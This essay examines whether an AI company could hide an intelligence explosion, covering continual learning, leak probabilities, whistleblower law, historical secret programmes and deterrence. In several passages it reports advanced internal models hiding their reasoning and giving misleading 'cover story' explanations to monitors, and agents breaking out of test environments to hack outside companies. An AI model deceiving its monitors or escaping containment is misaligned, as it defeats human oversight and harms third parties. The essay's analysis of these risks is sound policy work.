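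But an AI that learns on the spot doesn't need to have practised every job beforehand. A developer could in principle build a very fast learner in secret, and it could acquire the missing skills after it left the data centre. Reed rejects this possibility, again because he thinks such a learner would need varied problems to develop on. That requirement would apply to I. J. Good's machine, which was supposed to surpass people at every intellectual activity, but it might not apply to a project that only wanted a decisive lead in certain fields. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the external systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. Breaking into computers is close enough to coding that a model can become dangerously good at it without learning from a large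 number of users.

Even where outside practice is necessary, it may not take millions of users. Patel himself expects diminishing returns. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a lot from their work, the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would learn anything important that the others had missed. He guesses that improvement might follow a power law in the number of copies. If so, going from one thousand copies to one million would reduce errors by the same factor as going from one copy to one thousand. Most of the absolute improvement would come early, but a developer that needed very high reliability would still have a reason to deploy a million copies.

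If thousands of copies were enough, a few large organisations could supply the work. calebp suggests that a company might raise money by giving limited access to its best models to an industry such as quantitative finance, where intellectual work pays extremely well. This would also provide real problems and demanding judges. Reed mentions a more extreme alternative, in which an AI company recreates parts of the economy itself, for instance by building factories whose workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks that would be slow and very expensive. Neighbours and suppliers would probably notice it too.

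### Continual learning in 2026

Researchers disagreed about how soon models would learn on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

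By the spring, that had not visibly happened. In *Why We Need Continual Learning*, published in April, Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026) compared language models to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. They work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, so they have an interest in presenting unsolved problems as opportunities. Other investors evidently see an opportunity too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, reports that a start-up called Noeri has raised $110 million to build models that keep learning after release. In August, Patel still described continual learning as a future development.

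Cursor's rapid updates are a partial version of continual learning. Composer improves every few hours, but in batches, on one kind of work, and with engineers watching for cheating. A model that learned continually in Patel's sense would also remember what one company had taught it. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel distinguishes this from the harder task of merging what thousands of separately trained copies have learned into one model, which he expects developers to solve later.

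*What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote talk at a conference on the subject, warns that many methods of testing and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. Patel adds that users might deliberately teach a shared model something harmful. Both problems give a cautious developer a reason to try continual learning with its own staff and agents before letting a model learn from the public.

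The economics might also favour starting in-house. Patel estimates that, for a model built like DeepSeek V3, a developer must run more than about 2,400 streams of text on the same weights at once to use its chips efficiently. A constantly updated model serving one person might waste over 99% of that efficiency. If each agent counts as one stream, Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents could fill about a dozen separately updated versions. This comparison is rough because agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to run, but it suggests that a leading developer has enough internal work to use the technique efficiently.

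### Pressure to release, and what users would notice

If continual learning did come to depend on customers, competition would discourage secrecy. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Patel argues that with continual learning, such a delay would give a rival four months of experience. The rival's model might be worse at release and still end up ahead. Nothing technical would force a release, so a company might accept that disadvantage if it already had a large lead or expected its internal agents to teach the model more than customers could. So far the pressure has been too weak to end such delays, since OpenAI had still given no release date for its mathematics model in October 2026.

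Users might also miss the improvement, at least for a while. Cursor offered new versions of Composer through Auto, a setting that lets the editor choose the model, and no individual programmer would notice that edits survive 2.28% more often. OpenAI didn't announce its GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. An intelligence explosion would involve much larger changes, or small ones that added up very quickly. Anyone who gave the public model the same test every week would then have a series of dated results, which outsiders now lack between releases.

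Separate versions for separate customers would make such tests less informative. If a bank's copy learned from the bank's work and that knowledge wasn't shared with other copies, someone testing the ordinary version wouldn't see how good the bank's had become. Patel thinks governments that want to check such models should inspect developers monthly or quarterly, because there would no longer be a clear moment when training ends and deployment begins.

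## Could the people involved keep the secret?

In *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, calebp sets out the usual argument that employees would talk. An intelligence explosion would take substantial resources, so many people inside the company would know that research had sped up enormously. AI company employees don't take secrecy very seriously, and a secret that hundreds of people know is very hard to keep.

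People outside the company would also know parts of the secret. Builders know where the data halls are, and suppliers know what equipment went into them. Investors want to know what they are paying for, especially if the project costs $10 billion to $100 billion, the range calebp uses.

A simple model shows how quickly these risks add up. Suppose each of n people has the same probability p of leaking in a year, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's. Then:

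Chance of no leak in a year = (1 − p)^n

The table uses p = 0.5%, which means that one person in 200 talks each year.

| People who know | No leak in a year | No leak in three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 61% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 29% |

The 0.5% is only an illustration. When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on n multiplied by p, so telling a tenth as many people helps about as much as choosing people who are a tenth as likely to talk. A secret is also easier to keep for a shorter time, and calebp suggests that an intelligence explosion might need to last only a few months. Even 1,000 people have some chance of staying silent for three months.

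But people don't decide independently whether to talk. Colleagues see the same alarming test result or the same unfair dismissal, and someone who sees others speak out may find it easier to follow. Suppose that 1,000 people know the secret. In nine years out of ten, each has only a 0.05% chance of leaking, but in the tenth year something frightens them and the chance rises to 4.55%. The average is still 0.5%, yet the chance of getting through a randomly chosen year without a leak is about 55%, compared with under 1% if each person's chance were 0.5% every year. An intelligence explosion would probably make for a frightening year, and in such a year even a group of ten would have only a 63% chance of keeping the secret.

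The model also treats all leaks alike. A builder who mentions a large order of cooling equipment reveals much less than a researcher who describes the AI. Someone who tells only a foreign government, as Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project did, doesn't inform the public.

It is hard to estimate n for a real company. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, anyone who could access OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Most of the code was in one shared repository, and staff kept much of the research documentation on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights. In August 2026, a senior executive moved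 a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. So n may once have counted much of the technical staff, but OpenAI is trying to reduce it.

### AI workers instead of human confidants

calebp replies to the usual argument with the line "Three can keep a secret if two are AIs". Since AI would be doing the research, a very small team of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers. Those workers would have no life outside the company, and their employer could inspect everything they wrote. Few human researchers would accept such conditions. In the model above, cutting the number of people who know from 1,000 to 20 raises the chance of a year without a leak from under 1% to 90%.

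One of calebp's reviewers doubted that a company would do this, because management would respect its employees' wishes and large organisations are slow to change. calebp thought both points were reasonable but would matter little if senior leaders really wanted such a team.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers who hand their work over to AI still know that AI is doing it. The number of people who must keep the secret falls only if those researchers never learned it, or if what they knew is out of date by the time it matters.

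The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show a small team running a frontier laboratory. By Anthropic's own count, people were still doing or closely supervising about three-quarters of its research and development in August, although that share was falling fast.

Unreliable AI workers may also need more people to watch them. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave misleading "cover story" explanations to satisfy human monitors. A company could use other AIs as monitors, but it would then have to trust those AIs. The RAND paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Replacing people with AI reduces the number of human accomplices, but nobody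 has established how loyal the AIs would be.

### How AI agents give secrets away

An AI agent can expose a project by accident. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the agent was using two models, one an advanced internal prototype. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI said five days later that it was responsible.

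On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

In both cases the agents created witnesses the developer hadn't chosen. But Hugging Face at first knew only that someone had broken in, and the public learned about the prototype because OpenAI disclosed it. A covert project might not disclose its role, and investigators would then have to trace the attack themselves.

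AI tools can also help people find secrets. In October, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, he had also used an employee AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. In July, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and then used that access to reach the shared code repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it.

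The leak calculation should therefore include the agents. If 30,000 of them each had a one-in-20,000 chance of exposing the project in a year, the chance of no exposure would be about 22%. This figure assumes that the agents act independently, which is an even worse assumption for them than for people. Copies of one model share the same weights, so whatever leads one copy to break out could lead thousands of others to do the same.

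### Would anyone believe a warning?

A leak ends the secret only if people believe it. calebp imagines an AI researcher announcing on social media that the intelligence explosion has started and describing something they have just seen. If the researcher says the company's AI can design bioweapons or greatly speed up research, readers may dismiss it as hype, because they have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. Pointing to huge new data centres wouldn't help much, since companies are building those anyway. calebp is a little more optimistic that people would believe a claim that the AI has already caused real-world harm.

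A commenter under the post thought a whistleblower would need proof, such as the models' research results or logs of them working on their own. Internal papers about the breakthroughs or a large enough volume of correspondence might also be sufficient. Another comment raised the risk that people would ignore a true alarm after repeated false ones. After this exchange, calebp thought it a bit more likely that whistleblowers could make credible claims. calebp also advised potential whistleblowers to decide in advance what they would need to see, whom they would contact and what evidence would convince that person.

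The most convincing documents may be the most dangerous to publish, because a paper that explains a breakthrough well enough to prove it could also help a rival repeat it. An employee could avoid this risk by showing the material privately to a regulator or an independent evaluator, but the public would then have to trust their judgment of evidence it couldn't see.

Mathematical proofs are easier to share. According to Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. Other mathematicians can check a proof without trusting Anthropic or learning how the model works. Such a result is strong evidence of a model's ability, but it doesn't show how soon the next model will arrive, and a company that wanted secrecy wouldn't present it.

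### What staff disclosed in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but didn't call for an immediate halt. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and, according to Fortune (2026), the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

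A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. By the next day there were 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the newsletter writer thezvi. An earlier letter, from June 2024, had only 13 signatories, and The Hill reported at the time that six of them were anonymous. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns.

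The growth from 13 signatories to more than 1,200 suggests that staff had become much more willing to warn the public, but the 2026 letter didn't reveal a secret. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, which the companies were already saying. Signing a letter alongside the chief executive is less risky than exposing something the chief executive wants to hide. Even so, nearly a quarter of those who signed on the first day withheld their names.

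The November disclosures were closer to a real leak. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said these models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

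OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

If 5,000 people knew about these models, two dozen sources would be about 0.5% of them, the same rate as in the leak calculation. The 5,000 figure is a guess, and some of the sources may not have been employees. The sources all spoke to the same journalist for the same story, which illustrates why the model shouldn't treat leaks as independent.

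Politicians took the warnings seriously. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who said the American people deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. By contrast, Jensen Huang of Nvidia has called such fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, although he also said that the laboratories would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe.

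So the public didn't simply dismiss the story as hype, as calebp had feared it would. The Hugging Face break-in and the mathematical results probably helped by giving people some reason to believe anonymous sources. But nobody could tell from "far more powerful" whether research was going twice as fast or ten times as fast.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Employees who speak out can put their money or their jobs at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes two cases at OpenAI. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026, it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the two events were unconnected.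 Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove otherwise, which discourages everyone who still works there from speaking out.

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. One federal act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Private employees are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal conduct. An intelligence explosion isn't illegal in itself, so an engineer who reported one might have no protection.

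California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, fills part of this gap. It prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Employers must also provide an anonymous reporting process. If an employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* explains.

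But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, as Luskin (2025) points out in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. It leaves out contractors and most other staff. The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A researcher on a training team who learned that AI had taken over most of the work might not be covered. A colleague in a safety role would be, but would still have to connect the faster research to a possible disaster of that size.

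Other states have begun to protect or encourage AI whistleblowers. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that protects employees who raise AI safety concerns, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower protections, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* reports that New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to file confidential complaints through a secure website.

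The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting employees who report a substantial and specific danger from AI even if nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to speed up the original bill by seeking unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The defence bill's future was also uncertain after the midterm elections, as Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explains.

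Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill, which includes whistleblower protection, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). By late November, none of the federal proposals had become law.

Better whistleblower protection would make people more likely to speak out, but it would matter much less for a very small team. If it doubled each person's annual chance of leaking from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of a year without a leak would fall from 61% to 37% for 100 people, but only from 95% to 90% for ten.

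Protection also works differently if the government runs the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a formal channel for dissent, with a representative to speak for staff who want to remain anonymous. It also recommends an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Warnings about dangerous capabilities would go to the project's board, nominated officials and internal risk teams. They could all learn about an intelligence explosion within hours without the public hearing about it.

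## Would a rival government find out?

Even if no employee speaks up, a foreign intelligence service can recruit one, break into the company's computers or photograph its buildings. It can also keep what it learns secret. The best evidence on how well such spying works comes from earlier secret programmes, some of which employed far more people than any AI company does.

### The Manhattan Project

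The American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War had 125,310 workers at its peak. Many more worked on it in total because people kept leaving. Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that half a million people, or about one American in 250, worked on the bomb during the war. At Hanford, a site in Washington state, about 20% of the construction workers left in an average month. The programme cost about $2 billion at the time. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars.

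Congress paid for all this without most of its members knowing. At first, officials used money that Congress had approved for other purposes. By 1944 they needed more, so they persuaded congressional leaders to hide $800 million in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, says only seven or eight legislators knew. One of them apparently told a journalist. House Speaker Sam Rayburn told the journalist that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the journalist didn't.

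Other legislators had some idea of the project. Albert Engel, a congressman who investigated military waste, became suspicious when officials repeatedly refused to let him visit the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee. In an internal memo, Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) noted that members of Congress had also "heard a good deal" about the project from their constituents.

The Manhattan Project's official history records more than 1,500 leaks of secret information to unauthorised people and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. Some of the alarms were false. When clergymen in the South began preaching about the energy in uranium-235, investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

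Germany and Japan heard rumours, but neither got a spy into the project, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The Soviet Union got several, although it was an American ally. It first heard of British and American talk of a bomb in September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up its organisation to build one. The source was probably John Cairncross, a private secretary in the British government. In April 1942, a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to Stalin after noticing that British and American scientists had suddenly almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission, a clue that they were working on it in secret.

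The most valuable information came from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass spied there at the same time without knowing about one another. Like most of the Soviet Union's sources on the project, they were motivated by political conviction rather than money. OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months.

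A fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019, as Gibson (2025) notes in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*. Wellerstein puts the number of contractors' employees at Los Alamos and related sites at a couple of thousand at most, which would mean roughly one known spy for every 500 people. If each person in a secret project had the same 0.2% chance of spying for a particular rival, the chance of at least one spy would be 4% in a team of 20, 18% in a team of 100 and 86% in a team of 1,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because leaving soldiers such as Greenglass out of the employment figure makes the spy rate too high, while any undiscovered spies would make it too low.

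### Programmes that took longer to find

The Soviet Union kept a larger secret for longer. After signing a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, it spent nearly two decades running a programme to make them. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 research institutes and production plants under civilian cover, plus five military facilities. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, who helped run the civilian part, describes more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

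Western governments had reasons to suspect that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people, though Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, described a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected.

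Nuclear sites are closer to data centres, since they are large buildings with unusual equipment. Three cases ended differently:

- **Natanz, Iran.** In August 2002, an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site there. Commercial satellite images later supported the claim, and UN inspectors visited in 2003. The site was a uranium enrichment plant designed for about 50,000 centrifuges.
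- **Fordow, Iran.** The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed this smaller enrichment plant, built into a mountain, in September 2009. Iran had told the inspectors about it only days earlier, but American officials said they had been watching it for years.
- **Al Kibar, Syria.** Israel bombed a building in the desert in September 2007. American officials later said it had contained a nearly finished reactor, and released photographs taken inside. Syria denied this, but the UN's nuclear agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

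Small programmes can leak too. From 1943, American codebreakers worked on Soviet intelligence telegrams in a project called Venona, which later helped to expose Fuchs. The US government kept Venona secret from the public until 1995, and let Hall go free rather than reveal the intercepts in court. But the Soviet Union knew about the project by the end of the 1940s, from an agent among the codebreakers and from Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow.

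| Programme | Size | Time hidden | Hidden from | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,310 workers at peak | About 3 years | Germany and Japan | The US government, after using the bomb |
| Manhattan Project | As above | Hardly at all | Soviet Union | Spies |
| Soviet biological weapons | Nearly 50 civilian sites and 5 military ones | Nearly 20 years | Western governments, in part | Defectors |
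| Natanz | Plant for about 50,000 centrifuges | About 2 years | UN inspectors and the public | Exile group, then satellite images |
| Fordow | Plant for about 3,000 centrifuges | About 3 years | UN inspectors and the public | Western intelligence |
| Al Kibar | One reactor | About 6 years | Israel and the United States | Photographs from inside |
| Venona | Small codebreaking team | About 5 years | Soviet Union | Spies |
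| Venona | As above | About 50 years | The public | Declassification |

In most of these cases, the decisive information came from people. Satellite images helped analysts confirm what Natanz was, but at Al Kibar the outer walls hid the shape of the reactor, and analysts needed pictures from inside to be sure what it was. Similarly, a rival government might know exactly where a data centre was and still need a source inside to learn what the computers were doing.

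We can't estimate from the table how often secrecy fails, because it omits any programme that nobody discovered. Parts of the discovered programmes may also still be secret. Years after the Soviet Union collapsed, a report from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies said that the larger, Defence Ministry part of the biological weapons programme remained unknown to outsiders, at least in the published literature. On the other hand, rivals may have known about some of these programmes for longer than the table suggests, because intelligence agencies often don't announce what they find, as Fordow illustrates.

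### How an AI project differs

An AI project would depend on commercial suppliers for its chips, cooling and electrical equipment, and some of those suppliers may be in the rival's own country. American data centres, for example, use important components from Chinese manufacturers. Suppliers can infer something about the size of a site even from an honest order, and smuggling chips leaves traces too. Companies have less reason to keep quiet in peacetime. The Manhattan Project also bought from private companies, but its planners could rely on wartime censorship and appeals to patriotism.

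Its staff would probably be more international, too. That gives intelligence services more ways to put pressure on people, for instance through relatives at home. But nationality is a poor guide to who will spy. Hall and Greenglass were Americans, and nobody had to threaten them. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer now at RAND, expects AI to produce unusual motives of this kind. The article appeared in the CIA's journal but gives only his own views. He points out that many people in AI are conflicted about their work. Someone who believes that AI could destroy humanity may care little about which country is ahead, and might talk to whichever government seems most likely to be careful.

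A spy can also take much more from an AI project than spies could take from the Manhattan Project. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed design information, but the country still didn't explode its own bomb until four years after the first American test, partly because it first had to produce the plutonium. Model weights are a finished product that a rival with enough chips could run immediately. The rival could also test the model to learn how capable it is, which satellite images don't show. But stealing the weights is much harder than finding out that the project exists, so a rival might learn about the project without getting the weights.

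Hacking makes a secret project easier to discover. Soviet spies had to meet couriers and hand over papers, but hackers could steal AI research from the company networks where researchers discuss their results. If AI systems did most of the research, a foreign service would have fewer people to recruit but perhaps more written records to steal. A team of 20 that directed thousands of AI agents would leave instructions, experiment logs and test results on computers.

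The largest difference may be how much time a rival would have. Soviet intelligence had almost four years between the first report of the bomb and the first test, and most of the other programmes in the table lasted more than two years. calebp thinks a secret intelligence explosion might last only a few months. A rival that started looking when the explosion began would have to recruit someone, get a report out and interpret it before the situation changed again. A rival that already had a source in the company could learn about the explosion within days.

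### What spies may already have

Harris and Harris (2025) write in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the security consultancy Gladstone AI, that all the frontier laboratories in the United States "are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party, and that other powers have probably infiltrated them too. In an earlier investigation, insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his laboratory was "the leading Chinese AI lab".

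The 2025 report is based on twelve months of interviews with more than 100 people, including former intelligence officers, former state hackers, data-centre builders and staff of the leading AI companies. It also draws on tours of data centres with former special forces soldiers to assess physical security. The report concludes that Chinese-made parts could allow surveillance or sabotage, and that a competent adversary could easily obtain sensitive technical information from the AI laboratories.

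There is less evidence that attackers have done this than that they could. Harris and Harris cite some public cases, including Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and state-backed hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' data. None of these proves that China has a source in every laboratory. For that claim, the report relies on interviewees, most of whom it doesn't name, and parts of the text are blacked out. One former OpenAI researcher said the company's leaders knew that China had probably got in, then added that this was just his guess.

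"Penetrated" is also vague. It could mean that China has read one engineer's email or that it has the weights of every model. The report argues for urgent government action on security, so it may overstate the danger, though it notes that most of the laboratories had improved somewhat since the earlier investigation. It dates from April 2025, and the laboratories have changed their security since then.

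Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says security experts at major AI companies have told him that China has probably infiltrated the companies already and could take something if it really wanted to. When the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez asked him about the theft of model weights, he called it "quite plausible". His account gives the Gladstone claim some support, but both rely on unnamed insiders, perhaps including some of the same people.

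China probably knows a good deal about the leading American companies, but it is much less certain that it could follow a research programme week by week. Harris and Harris argue that the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does, because US agencies don't spy on American companies.

### A deterrent that depends on visibility

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence that depends on rival states being able to see each other's AI projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain permanent dominance through superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would expect this and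 therefore hold back.

For that to work, four things have to be true:

1. The rival knows that the project exists and where it is.
2. The rival can tell that the project is becoming dangerous and isn't just serving customers.
3. The rival still has time to disable it.
4. The government behind the project knows all this, and so doesn't try.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the first of these would usually hold. They say an American "Manhattan Project" for AI in the desert would be "easily observed by satellite". Burying it would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. They also write that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on what happens inside most AI companies. Espionage is therefore the first step on their ladder of escalation, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks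 and, in the extreme, physical attacks on data centres.

A rival government could easily detect a new compound in the desert. But if the intelligence explosion began in a well-known commercial data centre, the rival would depend almost entirely on spies and hackers to notice it.

Their reports would also go out of date faster. If a report takes six months to arrive and be believed, and research runs ten times faster than it does today, the project will have made five years of progress at today's pace by then. Governments also need time to decide what to do, and an intelligence explosion could be over before they act. Israel had photographs from inside Al Kibar by the spring of 2007 but didn't bomb the site until September, although the target was a single building.

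Rivals could step in earlier. They could watch a project for years while it bought chips and built data centres, and threaten to act once AI was doing, say, half of the research. But an early threshold would also cover many companies doing ordinary work. By Anthropic's own count, AI was already doing about a quarter of its research in August 2026, and it isn't clear at what percentage another state should attack. A state could also act on a false alarm. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction and found no stockpiles. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that rumours alone could make a state fear that its rival was about to take the gamble.

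The fourth condition creates a different problem, because spies try to hide what they know. In July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual power. Stalin seemed barely interested, and Truman didn't realise that Stalin had known about the project for years. A government that wrongly believes its project is secret won't be deterred by a rival that is watching it.

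Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want more openness than espionage provides, and suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. These would also protect data centres that only serve consumers. An AI inspector could examine the code on site and report a simple verdict without revealing company secrets. They describe this idea as speculative but increasingly plausible, and add that it could help in a far future when AI development needs fewer computers. If small projects become dangerous sooner, the inspections won't be ready in time.

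### Secret from Americans but not from China?

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), Kokotajlo expects AGI to be trained in secret by default. He thinks the secret would be kept from the American public but not from China, because of espionage. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress, and writes that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did.

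The usual justification for secrecy is that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. Kokotajlo used to believe this, but he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that publishing a system's capabilities and the arguments for its safety would mostly tell China things it already knew. If he is right, a secret project would gain little against its main rival while keeping out scientists and voters who might have spotted its mistakes.

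History partly supports Kokotajlo's claim. Venona fits the pattern even more clearly than the bomb, since the Soviet Union learned of it more than forty years before the American public. But Germany and Japan were also rivals, and neither infiltrated the Manhattan Project. Moscow succeeded because it had a large spy network and many sympathisers in the right jobs. China has skilled hackers and close scientific ties with the United States, but few AI researchers are likely to spy for it out of loyalty to Chinese communism. Kokotajlo's claim is therefore plausible for China but may not hold for every rival.

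The other half of the claim looks weaker after 2026. During the war, a Speaker could stop a story by appealing to patriotism, but in November 2026 the press published insiders' warnings about unreleased models. A foreign intelligence service with access to internal test results could still have known much more than the press did.

A reader who replied to Kokotajlo objected that American AI companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. So even if publication told China nothing new, it could help domestic competitors and the developers of open models by pointing them towards the methods that work.

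Kokotajlo's argument is about an American project, and a Chinese one might be harder for the United States to follow. OSTI notes that during the Second World War the American and British secret services had no agents in Moscow, while hundreds of Americans were supplying the Soviet Union with secrets. American intelligence has far greater technical means today, but Mulligan warns that case officers, the CIA staff who recruit foreign sources, often lack the background to recognise valuable information about AI. He wants all of them to have basic training in the subject and to ask about, among other things, the performance of frontier models.

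## Would an AI company want to hide its progress, and how much has stayed hidden so far?

A company that expects China to find out anyway may still want to hide its progress from everyone else. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, by calebp, lists concerns about theft, competition, government intervention and public panic as motives, and these require different amounts of secrecy. A company that fears theft has to guard its weights and research notes, but it can still announce what its model can do. A company that fears regulators or rivals has to hide the capability itself, because news of it would make them act.

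The commercial reasons for openness may also weaken. AI companies now sell their best models to millions of people, but calebp expects them to care less about consumers once those models can do AI research. The home government could push for secrecy too. If officials think superintelligence will give the first country to build it a huge strategic advantage, they will want the company to work for national security, and large military projects are secret by default. A company that wants to stay out of such a project has a reason to hide its progress from officials.

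Outsiders might fall behind even if nobody plans it. calebp points out that government testing institutes may lack access to the newest systems. Even with access, they may not want to rely on a model that could be subtly sabotaging their work. The company's staff would then have much better tools than the people meant to oversee the company.

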